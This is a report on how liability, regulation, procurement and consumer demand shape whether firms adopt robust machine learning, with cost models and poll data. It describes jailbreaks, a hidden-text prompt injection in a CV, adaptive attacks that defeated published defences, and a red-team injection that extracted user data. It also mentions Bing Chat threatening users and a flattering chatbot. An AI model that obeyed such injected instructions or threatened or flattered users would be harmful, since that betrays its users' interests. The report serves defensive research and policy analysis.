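# How public opinion, law and procurement push robust machine learning into products

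## What robust machine learning is, and how outside pressure reaches a product

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model that recognises road signs learns from thousands of labelled photographs, and a chatbot's model learns from a large part of the written internet. Robustness is how well such a model keeps its intended behaviour when inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an attacker. Interest in robustness grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently found an efficient way to construct inputs that neural networks misclassify, and researchers have since built hundreds of defended models. Few of their methods reached products on technical merit alone, so this report examines when users, buyers, courts, regulators and standards bodies have pushed firms to adopt them, and whether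 the products improved.

### Four kinds of failure

A model can fail even when nobody intends harm. A car's camera system that learned to spot pedestrians from daytime footage may miss them at night, because dark, grainy images look very different from its training data. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists lighting, weather, sensor noise and image compression among the causes. Upgrading equipment can also cause it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine changes the look of every image its software receives.

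An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an attack in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier stopped recognising them. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes push its answer furthest towards a mistake. An attacker without a copy can send in trial inputs and watch the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

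Chatbots brought two more problems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A user who cannot get weapons advice by asking directly might ask for it as background to a spy thriller, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a prompt of this sort got past a defence built to stop it. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text ordering the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one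 stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Its design does not separate instructions from the material they apply to, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

These failures need to be measured differently. Average accuracy over a few thousand night-time pictures is a fair guide to how a camera will do at night, because the scenes it sees aren't chosen to make it fail. An attacker looks for inputs the model gets wrong, so a model that gives the right answer on 99% of possible inputs offers little protection if someone can find the other 1% at will.

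### What researchers offer, and what it costs

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. At each step, the training program takes an example, searches for the small alteration that damages the model's answer most, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. For language models, developers train on jailbreaks and injections they have collected or generated. The search has to be repeated against the current model throughout training; Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed set of old attacks fails quickly against new ones. The search takes a lot of computing, which *Generalist++* (2025) gives as the reason few people use the method at large scale. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, on average by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points against comparable undefended networks on the four image benchmarks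 in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026).

A certified defence proves that a model's output cannot change within a stated range of input changes. Written out, a certificate of radius r for an input x guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, where f(x) is the model's answer. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. A small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely move the vote, and the margin of victory sets the radius:

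r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's vote share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, r is about 0.64. On the usual scale for colour values, that is less than the distance covered by changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1. An attacker may spread a change of this size over the whole picture, but it is still small.

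*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) estimates that the voting takes around 2,000 runs of the model for every input. The paper's method cuts the certification step to a single run, but it replaces the guarantee for each input with a weaker one that holds on average. At most a chosen share of inputs (5% in the main test) will be certified after an attacker has changed the answer. The method certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Another approach needs only one run because it builds the network so that its output can never change much faster than its input. The best such model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gets 57.0% right on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, while the best conventional model in Bunzel's comparison gets 91%. The LipNeXt model is both right and provably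 stable on 41.2% of images, at a radius of about 0.14.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate proves only that a model's answer will not change, which does not make the answer correct. A picture that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong label, and a firm that treats the certificate as proof that the system is safe may drop other precautions.

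The remaining family of defences adds safeguards around the model without changing it. A misuse filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs for prohibited uses, and similar detectors look for injected instructions. Firms like these tools because they can add them without retraining anything. The drawbacks are extra computing and wrongly refused requests. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 prompt-injection defences, of which 33 need extra computing and 18 of those rely heavily on another language model. As for refusals, if one request in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, it will stop about 100 innocent requests for each attack it catches. Making the filter stricter increases the number of wrong refusals, because good attacks resemble ordinary text. One that Nasr and colleagues got past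 a detector read like an office memo about logging calendar changes. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) warns that frequent false alarms can lead an organisation to abandon its detector.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Any of these defences can look excellent if the test is easy enough. The common shortcut is to run a fixed list of known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. An adaptive attack is instead designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker runs an input against the defended system, scores the result, revises the input by hand or with a program, and tries again.

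Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. The attack that beat it presented the malicious steps as something the system had to complete before it could do the task. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model was still trying to fulfil it.

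*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on one small open model. Averaged across defences, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the adaptive runs used a subset of 40 already known to be vulnerable. Defences that resist attacks better also tend to make the system less useful. *PISmith* (2026) tested seven defences on another small model. Some kept the system useful but broke easily, while the others resisted better but badly damaged its usefulness.

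Most real attackers are not very strong, which is a fair objection to judging every defence by the strongest attacker. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The criminals had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used sophisticated optimisation. A defence that a research team can break may still stop many such attacks, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge for filters. But this is a claim about today's attackers, and a firm that relies on it should not describe its product as robust.

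### The model and the product around it

A firm can make a product safer without making its model more robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) base their argument on this distinction in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They treat robustness as a property of the model that has its own drawbacks, and security as covering everything around the model, including how the firm maintains, checks and deploys it. They conclude that most companies should address security first, because attacks on the model are often unlikely or have cheaper remedies.

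An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion among developers, that a system processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant reading a stranger's message then cannot forward the user's files, whatever the message tells it to do. The model is as easy to mislead as before, but the damage is much smaller. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, because people often want it to act on what it reads. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) notes that system-level defences generally reduce usefulness.

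*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can look for a secret that the firm already knows, but nobody can write an equally simple one for bad medical advice or a pedestrian missing from a camera's output.

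### How pressure reaches a firm

Some pressure reaches a firm before its product is on the market. A legislature can forbid sale until a product meets certain requirements, as the EU's AI Act does for uses it classes as high-risk, including medical devices. The firm then has a reason to act even if no customer has complained and nobody has been hurt. How much it does depends on how demanding the requirements are and whether anyone checks.

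Buyers also apply pressure through procurement, which is buying by governments or firms, including the conditions they write into contracts. A large buyer can insist on test results, a right to audit, or a deadline for repairing flaws, and can buy elsewhere if the seller refuses. This works only on sellers who want that buyer's business, and they may improve only the version that buyer gets. Published ratings help people without such bargaining power. An outside tester scores rival products, so buyers can see differences that were invisible before, but firms may learn to do well only on the rating's particular tests.

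After a failure, customers may also leave and newspapers may write about it. Raff and colleagues recall Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users steered it into posting racist messages, and a backlash followed. Public anger can make a firm act within days, but it mainly follows failures that make a good story, and a firm can end it by withdrawing a feature without making anything more robust.

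Courts apply pressure more slowly. When an injured person sues, the firm may have to pay damages and explain under oath what precautions it took, though a settlement can end the case before a judge rules on whether those precautions were adequate. Lawmakers and industry bodies can also decide in advance who pays through a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a failure to the party that did not adopt a safeguard.

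Several of these routes depend on a technical standard, which is a published and usually voluntary specification for a product or process. It may set performance levels, vocabulary or test methods. For example, ETSI, a European standards body, has one on baseline cyber security for AI systems. A voluntary standard gains force when a contract or a law refers to it. Under EU law, a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement.

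Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a product meets such requirements. Depending on the scheme, an independent body or the manufacturer itself tests samples, examines the design documents or audits the firm's working methods, then issues a declaration or certificate. A firm can satisfy a standard that calls for documented attack tests whatever the tests found, whereas a standard that caps the attack success rate requires a product that resists attacks.

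### How to tell whether pressure worked

Cars, payment cards, face recognition and AI chatbots have all come under some form of outside pressure. For each, the questions are whether the product was measurably more robust afterwards and whether something else could explain the change.

Showing that a product became more robust after outside pressure requires a test from before the pressure and a comparable one from after it, preferably by someone other than the manufacturer. A promise or a new policy is not enough. For distribution shift, repeating the original test on fresh examples is usually sufficient. For attackers, the second test has to include attacks adapted to the fix, because a firm can block every attack in the original test and leave the weakness in place. It also matters whether the firm repaired the feature or removed it, and whether the model changed or only the safeguards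 around it.

The second question is harder because the firm may have planned the improvement already, or a better sensor may have become cheap at about the same time. The most useful comparison is with firms that make similar products but did not face the pressure. If they improved just as much, the pressure probably did little. The question is especially hard to answer for AI products, because their developers replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model may resist more attacks for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit or headline that came before it.

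## Why firms seldom shipped robust models

A robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs every day, while the attack it guards against may never come. In 2023, Raff and colleagues used a small cost model of this tradeoff to show when robustness pays for itself and how a fine, lawsuit or ban can change a firm's decision.

### The break-even point

Suppose a firm's conventional model answers correctly on a share A of ordinary inputs. A robust version would be right on a share A − z, so z is the accuracy the firm gives up. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs the firm c_n, and a mistake caused by an attacker costs it c_a. These costs can differ greatly. If a bank's model wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the borrower may still repay it or a court may force repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

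Assume that every attack on the conventional model succeeds, and that the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not someone is attacking it. The expected cost per input is then:

Conventional: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A) + p·c_a

Robust: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A + z) + p·c_a·(1 − A + z)

The left-hand term in each line is the cost of ordinary mistakes, and the right-hand term is the cost of attacks. Setting the two lines equal, cancelling what appears in both and moving everything with a z to one side gives the break-even accuracy loss:

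z* = p·c_a·A / ((1 − p)·c_n + p·c_a)

The robust model is the cheaper choice if it gives up less accuracy than z*. (The simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print has lost a z from one term, but their worked example is correct.)

If a model is 95% accurate, one input in 100 is an attack, and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, then z*, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting, is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate. That rules out adversarial training, which lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 points in Bunzel's comparison. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, z* rises to about 48 points and almost any robust model is worth having.

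If the attack still does 100 times as much harm but the firm bears only 5% of it, because the rest falls on customers or strangers, the firm's c_a is only five times c_n and z* drops to about 4.6 points. Only the smallest accuracy losses in Bunzel's comparison would fall within that limit. Shipping the conventional model can then be cheaper for the firm even though the robust one would cost everyone less in total.

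The result is just as sensitive to how common attacks are. For the same 95%-accurate model, the break-even loss in percentage points is:

| Cost to the firm of an attacked error | 1 input in 1,000 is an attack | 1 input in 100 is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 times as much | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 25 times as much | 2.3 | 19 |
| 100 times as much | 8.6 | 48 |

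These figures leave out the cost of building the robust model. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. At the low end, a model that costs $10,000 to train ordinarily would cost $1 million to train robustly. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, one input in 100 is an attack, and the robust model loses 3.5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A firm that bears $100 per successful attack saves about 88 cents per input and recovers the extra training cost after roughly 1.1 million inputs. A firm that bears $5 saves about one cent per input and needs roughly 90 million. A firm that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost again each time.

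### How pressure changes the sum

Fines, damages and lost customers all raise c_a. If H is the total harm from a successful attack, s is the share the firm pays, and F is the additional fines and lost sales it expects, then c_a = s·H + F.

Liability affects s. A rule that made the firm in the example pay for all of the harm instead of 5% would raise its break-even point from 4.6 to 48 points. Fines and departing customers affect F. If they add the equivalent of 20 ordinary errors per successful attack, c_a rises from 5 to 25 and z* reaches about 19 points, which covers the whole range in Bunzel's comparison. But F is an expected value, so a regulator that catches one successful attack in 50 has to set the fine at the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary errors to have this effect. Customers add to F only if they notice the failure and can switch to another supplier, and most buyers can't see how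 robust a product is before something goes wrong.

A higher c_a also makes every other protection more attractive. A bank that has to refund more fraud could buy a robust fraud model or phone customers before large transfers. It will probably choose the cheaper option, so pressure that raises a firm's costs may make the product safer without changing the model.

A ban on selling the conventional version removes most of this calculation, because the firm must then choose between selling the robust version and selling nothing. It will accept the lost accuracy and the cost of training as long as some profit remains, even if it expects no attacks. A contract that only a robust product can win has the same effect on a smaller scale. But the firm gains nothing by exceeding the requirement, so it will do only enough to meet it.

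### Where the cost model is too simple

The most doubtful assumption is that the robust model makes no more mistakes under attack than at other times, which Raff and colleagues say is optimistic. Their text assumes that every attack on the robust model fails, although their equation uses the model's ordinary error rate for attacks. The discrepancy hardly matters because an error rate of zero would only move the equal-cost result from 0.95 to 1.01 points. A higher error rate under attack matters much more, and real robust models have one. The best LipNeXt image model, for example, can guarantee a right answer on far fewer images than it normally gets right.

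To allow for this, let q be the share of attacks that beat the conventional model and r the share that beat the robust one. The break-even point becomes:

z* = p·c_a·(q − r) / ((1 − p)·c_n)

For the firm that bears 5% of the harm, an r of 50% cuts z* from 4.6 to 2.5 points, which is less than the accuracy lost to adversarial training on any of Bunzel's benchmarks. If r equals q, z* is zero and the firm should give up no accuracy. For most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, r was close to q. Firms often had good reason to distrust the robustness figures in research papers.

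The conventional model may also resist attacks better than the calculation assumes. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. With q at 33% and r at 10%, the same firm's break-even point is about 1.2 points.

Finally, the calculation treats p as fixed and known. Attackers pick the easiest way in, so p can rise when a firm fixes its other weaknesses. Raff and colleagues expect p to rise eventually for any firm that works only on ordinary security and accuracy. To estimate p, they recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a firm checks 300 and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. This works only if the person checking can recognise an attack.

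### Practitioners from 2020 to 2023

Few firms appear to have made any such estimate. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. At each, they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect those systems (the paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28). Only six, all large firms or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was worried about phishing and malware, and found attacks on models "futuristic".

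Many of the analysts in the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks, and some organisations that rented models from cloud providers expected the provider to deal with the problem. The researchers worked at Microsoft, one of those providers. Their sample had no startups and leaned towards organisations that take security seriously, so the average firm at the time was probably less prepared.

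Actual attacks were hard to find. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 had seen someone get around an AI system at work. Only five of the incidents they described were attacks on machine learning. Two of the five were recognition errors in self-driving cars, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In a clearer case, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. Organisations with more past exposure and higher expected risk had more safeguards, as the cost model would predict. However, these safeguards included documentation and incident plans, so having many of them doesn't mean an organisation had a robust model.

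Firms also had reason to expect few attacks because outsiders had limited access to their models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that outsiders could usually either send inputs to a model and see its answers, or not reach it at all. Academic attacks often assumed more, such as control over much of the training data or an unrealistic number of trial inputs. But some attacks need only a few tries, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that firms did need protection.

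Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of what went on inside firms in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine-learning models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. One had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored a model for them in use.

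Mink and colleagues found that people learned what their projects, compliance training and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. One engineer had taken certifications to persuade big clients that the company took data privacy seriously. As far as Mink and colleagues knew, no comparable certificate existed for attacks on models, so clients could not have asked for one. The exception was a defence contractor whose team regularly dealt with such attacks, but even that team had to raise the subject because clients often didn't.

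The defence contractor thought a firm would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. An analyst who built financial models thought a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy and expect its security staff to adapt instead. Another participant thought customers would accept the loss if the project would otherwise collapse. Responsibility was often unclear, and several participants assumed it belonged to the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company.

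Some were also wrong about the risk. One engineer thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's systems, although customers could send inputs to its models over the internet. That belief would make p look close to zero when it wasn't. A study of 21 freelancers is too small to show how common such mistakes were, but it shows that a firm could skip robust models without ever weighing them up.

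Professional training may explain part of this. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This is weak evidence, because they surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 security conference.

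### What attackers were doing

Researchers and firms also had different attackers in mind. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. About 89% considered only deep learning, and 63% tested on images. The real attackers it found had little need to compute gradients, which are used to find the small change that will do most damage to a model's answer.

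Apruzzese and colleagues ran the phishing study that NIST describes. In July 2022 the commercial detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers checked half of these and found 100 evasive pages, so the full set would hold about 200, or at most around one in every thousand pages the detector analysed. The true share must be higher, because the uncertain set excludes pages that fooled the detector completely. The most common trick was to change the style of the company's name.

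A second case came from Facebook, where one of the co-authors worked. Its spam defences check whether an action looks automated, whether the account is genuine and whether the account behaves like a normal user. A model examines the content only after that. An attacker who sends thousands of trial images to find one that gets through is likely to fail the automation check, and blocked attackers can't tell which check blocked them. Making the content model more robust would therefore strengthen only the last of four defences.

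Simple tactics can still beat a good detector. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams beat all seven detectors on all ten pages. One was a single person, who finished within 12 days of the start. The firms in these studies had seen few attacks on their models, at least partly because criminals had easier options.

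### Who needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They reviewed eight well-known cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, and in most they found a cheaper remedy or no plausible attacker. In China, for example, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check and issue false invoices for $77 million. Raff and colleagues proposed requiring people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. In general they favour making it harder to submit inputs anonymously, adding rules that don't depend on the model, and retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. They admit that these measures inconvenience users and create work for staff.

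Only one of the eight cases left the firm little alternative to a robust model. The antivirus program Cylance kept a list of features typical of harmless software, and anyone with a copy could work out what was on it. Adding those features to malware got it past the detector. The company sold the program to the public, so it could not stop attackers from getting a copy.

Raff and colleagues list three groups that should take robustness seriously now: governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where a successful attack pays well, and companies whose models other businesses build on. They advise everyone else to include it in a long-term plan. This is sensible advice for a firm considering its own interests, but it does not settle whether the firm's customers would be better off with a robust model, since they may bear most of the harm and have no say in the decision.

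Firms seldom shipped robust models, even though leading AI companies appear to have reasons to work on robustness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten were mainly about robustness, compared with 31 on human feedback and 19 on understanding models' internal workings. Delaney and colleagues also judged how far each company's interests favoured each kind of research, and found three such reasons for robustness. It helps companies avoid embarrassments such as the 2023 launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users. Regulators may demand it in fields such as surgery and driving. It also allows companies to sell AI for uses where mistakes are expensive, which is why Delaney and colleagues call it "key to further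 commercializing AI systems". They accept that robustness can reduce peak performance, but think the trade-off will often be worth it.

These companies supply models that other businesses build on, so they fall under one of Raff and colleagues' exceptions. Besides preventing losses, robustness can bring them sales, which the break-even calculation leaves out. A hospital that won't buy an unreliable model at any price might buy a reliable one.

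Still, an interest in researching robustness does not amount to a decision to ship it, and Delaney and colleagues did not test their judgement of the companies' incentives against what the companies released. Their count of papers probably understates the companies' research, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it.

### What language models changed

Most of this evidence is about an earlier kind of product. Mink and colleagues' participants mainly built models for jobs such as forecasting sales or sorting images, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT from their 2023 survey. Few people have a reason to attack a sales forecasting model, and outsiders usually can't send it inputs.

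Chatbots take input from anyone, and attacking one may need no technical skill. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Microsoft team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The team found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that read both text and images usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the request was written across a picture. Jailbreaks written by hand also spread much more widely on internet forums than the strings of characters that researchers generate by computer. In the cost model, p is higher because nearly anyone can attack, and q is higher because even crude attempts succeed.

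Successful attacks have also become more harmful. A language model that can run programs or read private files does more damage when someone misleads it than a model that only sorts images. In one operation, the Microsoft team used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. It then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

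Attacks outside the laboratory have also become easier to find. In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a statement by Microsoft's security response centre that prompt injection through outside material is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. This gives no figure for p, and firms can report only the attacks they notice.

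Higher values of p and c_a strengthen the case for a robust model, but only if the model withstands attacks in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, and warn that this skill may make a model easier to jailbreak. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed. It recommends that only trusted staff use AI systems that handle sensitive operations until someone has verified the systems' defences. Several of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells such verification, but the advice matches what Raff and colleagues say about restricting who can submit inputs. This advice suits an internal tool, but a company that sells an email assistant to the public cannot choose its users or the people who email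 them.

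## What the public says it wants and what it pays for

The risk of losing customers can be one reason to ship a robust model, but only if buyers care enough about robustness to pay for it or to leave a product that lacks it. Polls provide plenty of evidence that people want AI to be safe. There is much less evidence that they pay for safety, and hardly any of it concerns robustness in particular.

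### What people tell pollsters

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and 43% thought current laws were adequate. Although 54% were wary of trusting AI, 66% used it regularly. Respondents doubted its safety and security more than its technical ability.

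American polls on AI regulation point the same way, although they word the question differently. The Gallup poll described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* asked people to weigh rules against speed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done enough, and Navigator Research asked whether people want more regulation or less in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave voters a counterargument before they chose.

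| Pollster | Respondents | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, spring 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
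| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Navigator Research | Americans, autumn 2026 | More regulation or less | 66% to 12% |

Support crosses party lines. In the Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules.

None of these questions covers resistance to attack or failure in unfamiliar conditions. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. The closest questions are about testing. In Gallup's poll, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found support among 1,690 US adults for making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems.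 Neither poll asked respondents what kind of safety test they had in mind, which could be anything from months of adaptive attacks to an afternoon of trying old jailbreaks.

Worry has not stopped people from using AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of US adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. Adoption might have been faster without the worry, but a firm looking at these two trends would have little reason to think that concern about AI drives customers away.

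### Experiments with prices and choices

Researchers can estimate what people would pay for a feature by asking them to choose from pairs of imaginary products that differ in price and features. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price gives its value in dollars. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did this with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. They valued a promise that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, answers without sponsored content at $6.46, and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97. Robustness was not one of the features.

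More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Knowing this predicted protective steps, such as deleting chat history, more strongly than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found stronger demand. Participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and on average they bid close to what the guarantee was worth. Those who chose personalised AI bid more. The paper suggests that this may be because the guarantee was certain, which real labels can seldom promise. For example, no seller of an email assistant can honestly guarantee that prompt injections will fail.

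*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing demand for robustness. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input, much like the certified defences described earlier. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group was told nothing about the AI adviser's quality, another that TÜV, a well-known German testing body, had certified it, and a third that a proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser. On average, the group told nothing handed over about €51,700, the TÜV group €54,500 and the proof group €56,000, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Trust scores were also about equal.

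Buyers may value proofs despite this result. The sums varied so much within each group that the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few thousand euros, and the money was imaginary. The description of the certificate also warned that it did not ensure correct functioning, which may have put people off. Still, if a proof of correct behaviour were a strong selling point, an experiment this size should have detected it.

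Safety also does poorly when people weigh it against other ethical principles. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI systems for medical care, bank loans or teaching, each described by some of 11 ethical principles. Participants valued privacy, fairness and transparency most, ahead of safety and security, which the researchers grouped under avoiding harm. The largest group, 47%, had no particular preference except for responsibility, the principle that someone should answer for what a system does.

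*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with how they rate those answers. In late 2023, 1,396 people scored the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100 in importance, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency. Among answers to the same prompt, those with one standard deviation more refusals or disclaimers were rated about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. Warnings and caveats made no difference to ratings.

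However, cautious wording is a poor measure of safety. Chen and colleagues found almost no link between it and how safe people judged an answer to be. They also found that people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong in it. Stated priorities can therefore affect choices when people can perceive the quality. Users cannot perceive robustness in an ordinary conversation, because nobody is attacking the model. Developers also train models on such ratings, so users' dislike of refusals can directly shape the product.

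### Do people leave?

There is even less evidence that people switch services because of safety. None of these studies followed customers after a failure to see who left, and the closest evidence is about trust. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. The rankings reflect general impressions, and Zou could not tell whether using a product makes people trust it or trusting it makes them choose it.

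*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something for an AI agent, but that trust had no significant link to how much they would pay. This suggests that a firm gains by seeming trustworthy enough to buy from, but gains little by seeming more trustworthy than that.

Warnings also have a small effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. Labels disclosing the flattery or its effects lowered people's stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect they would consider important.

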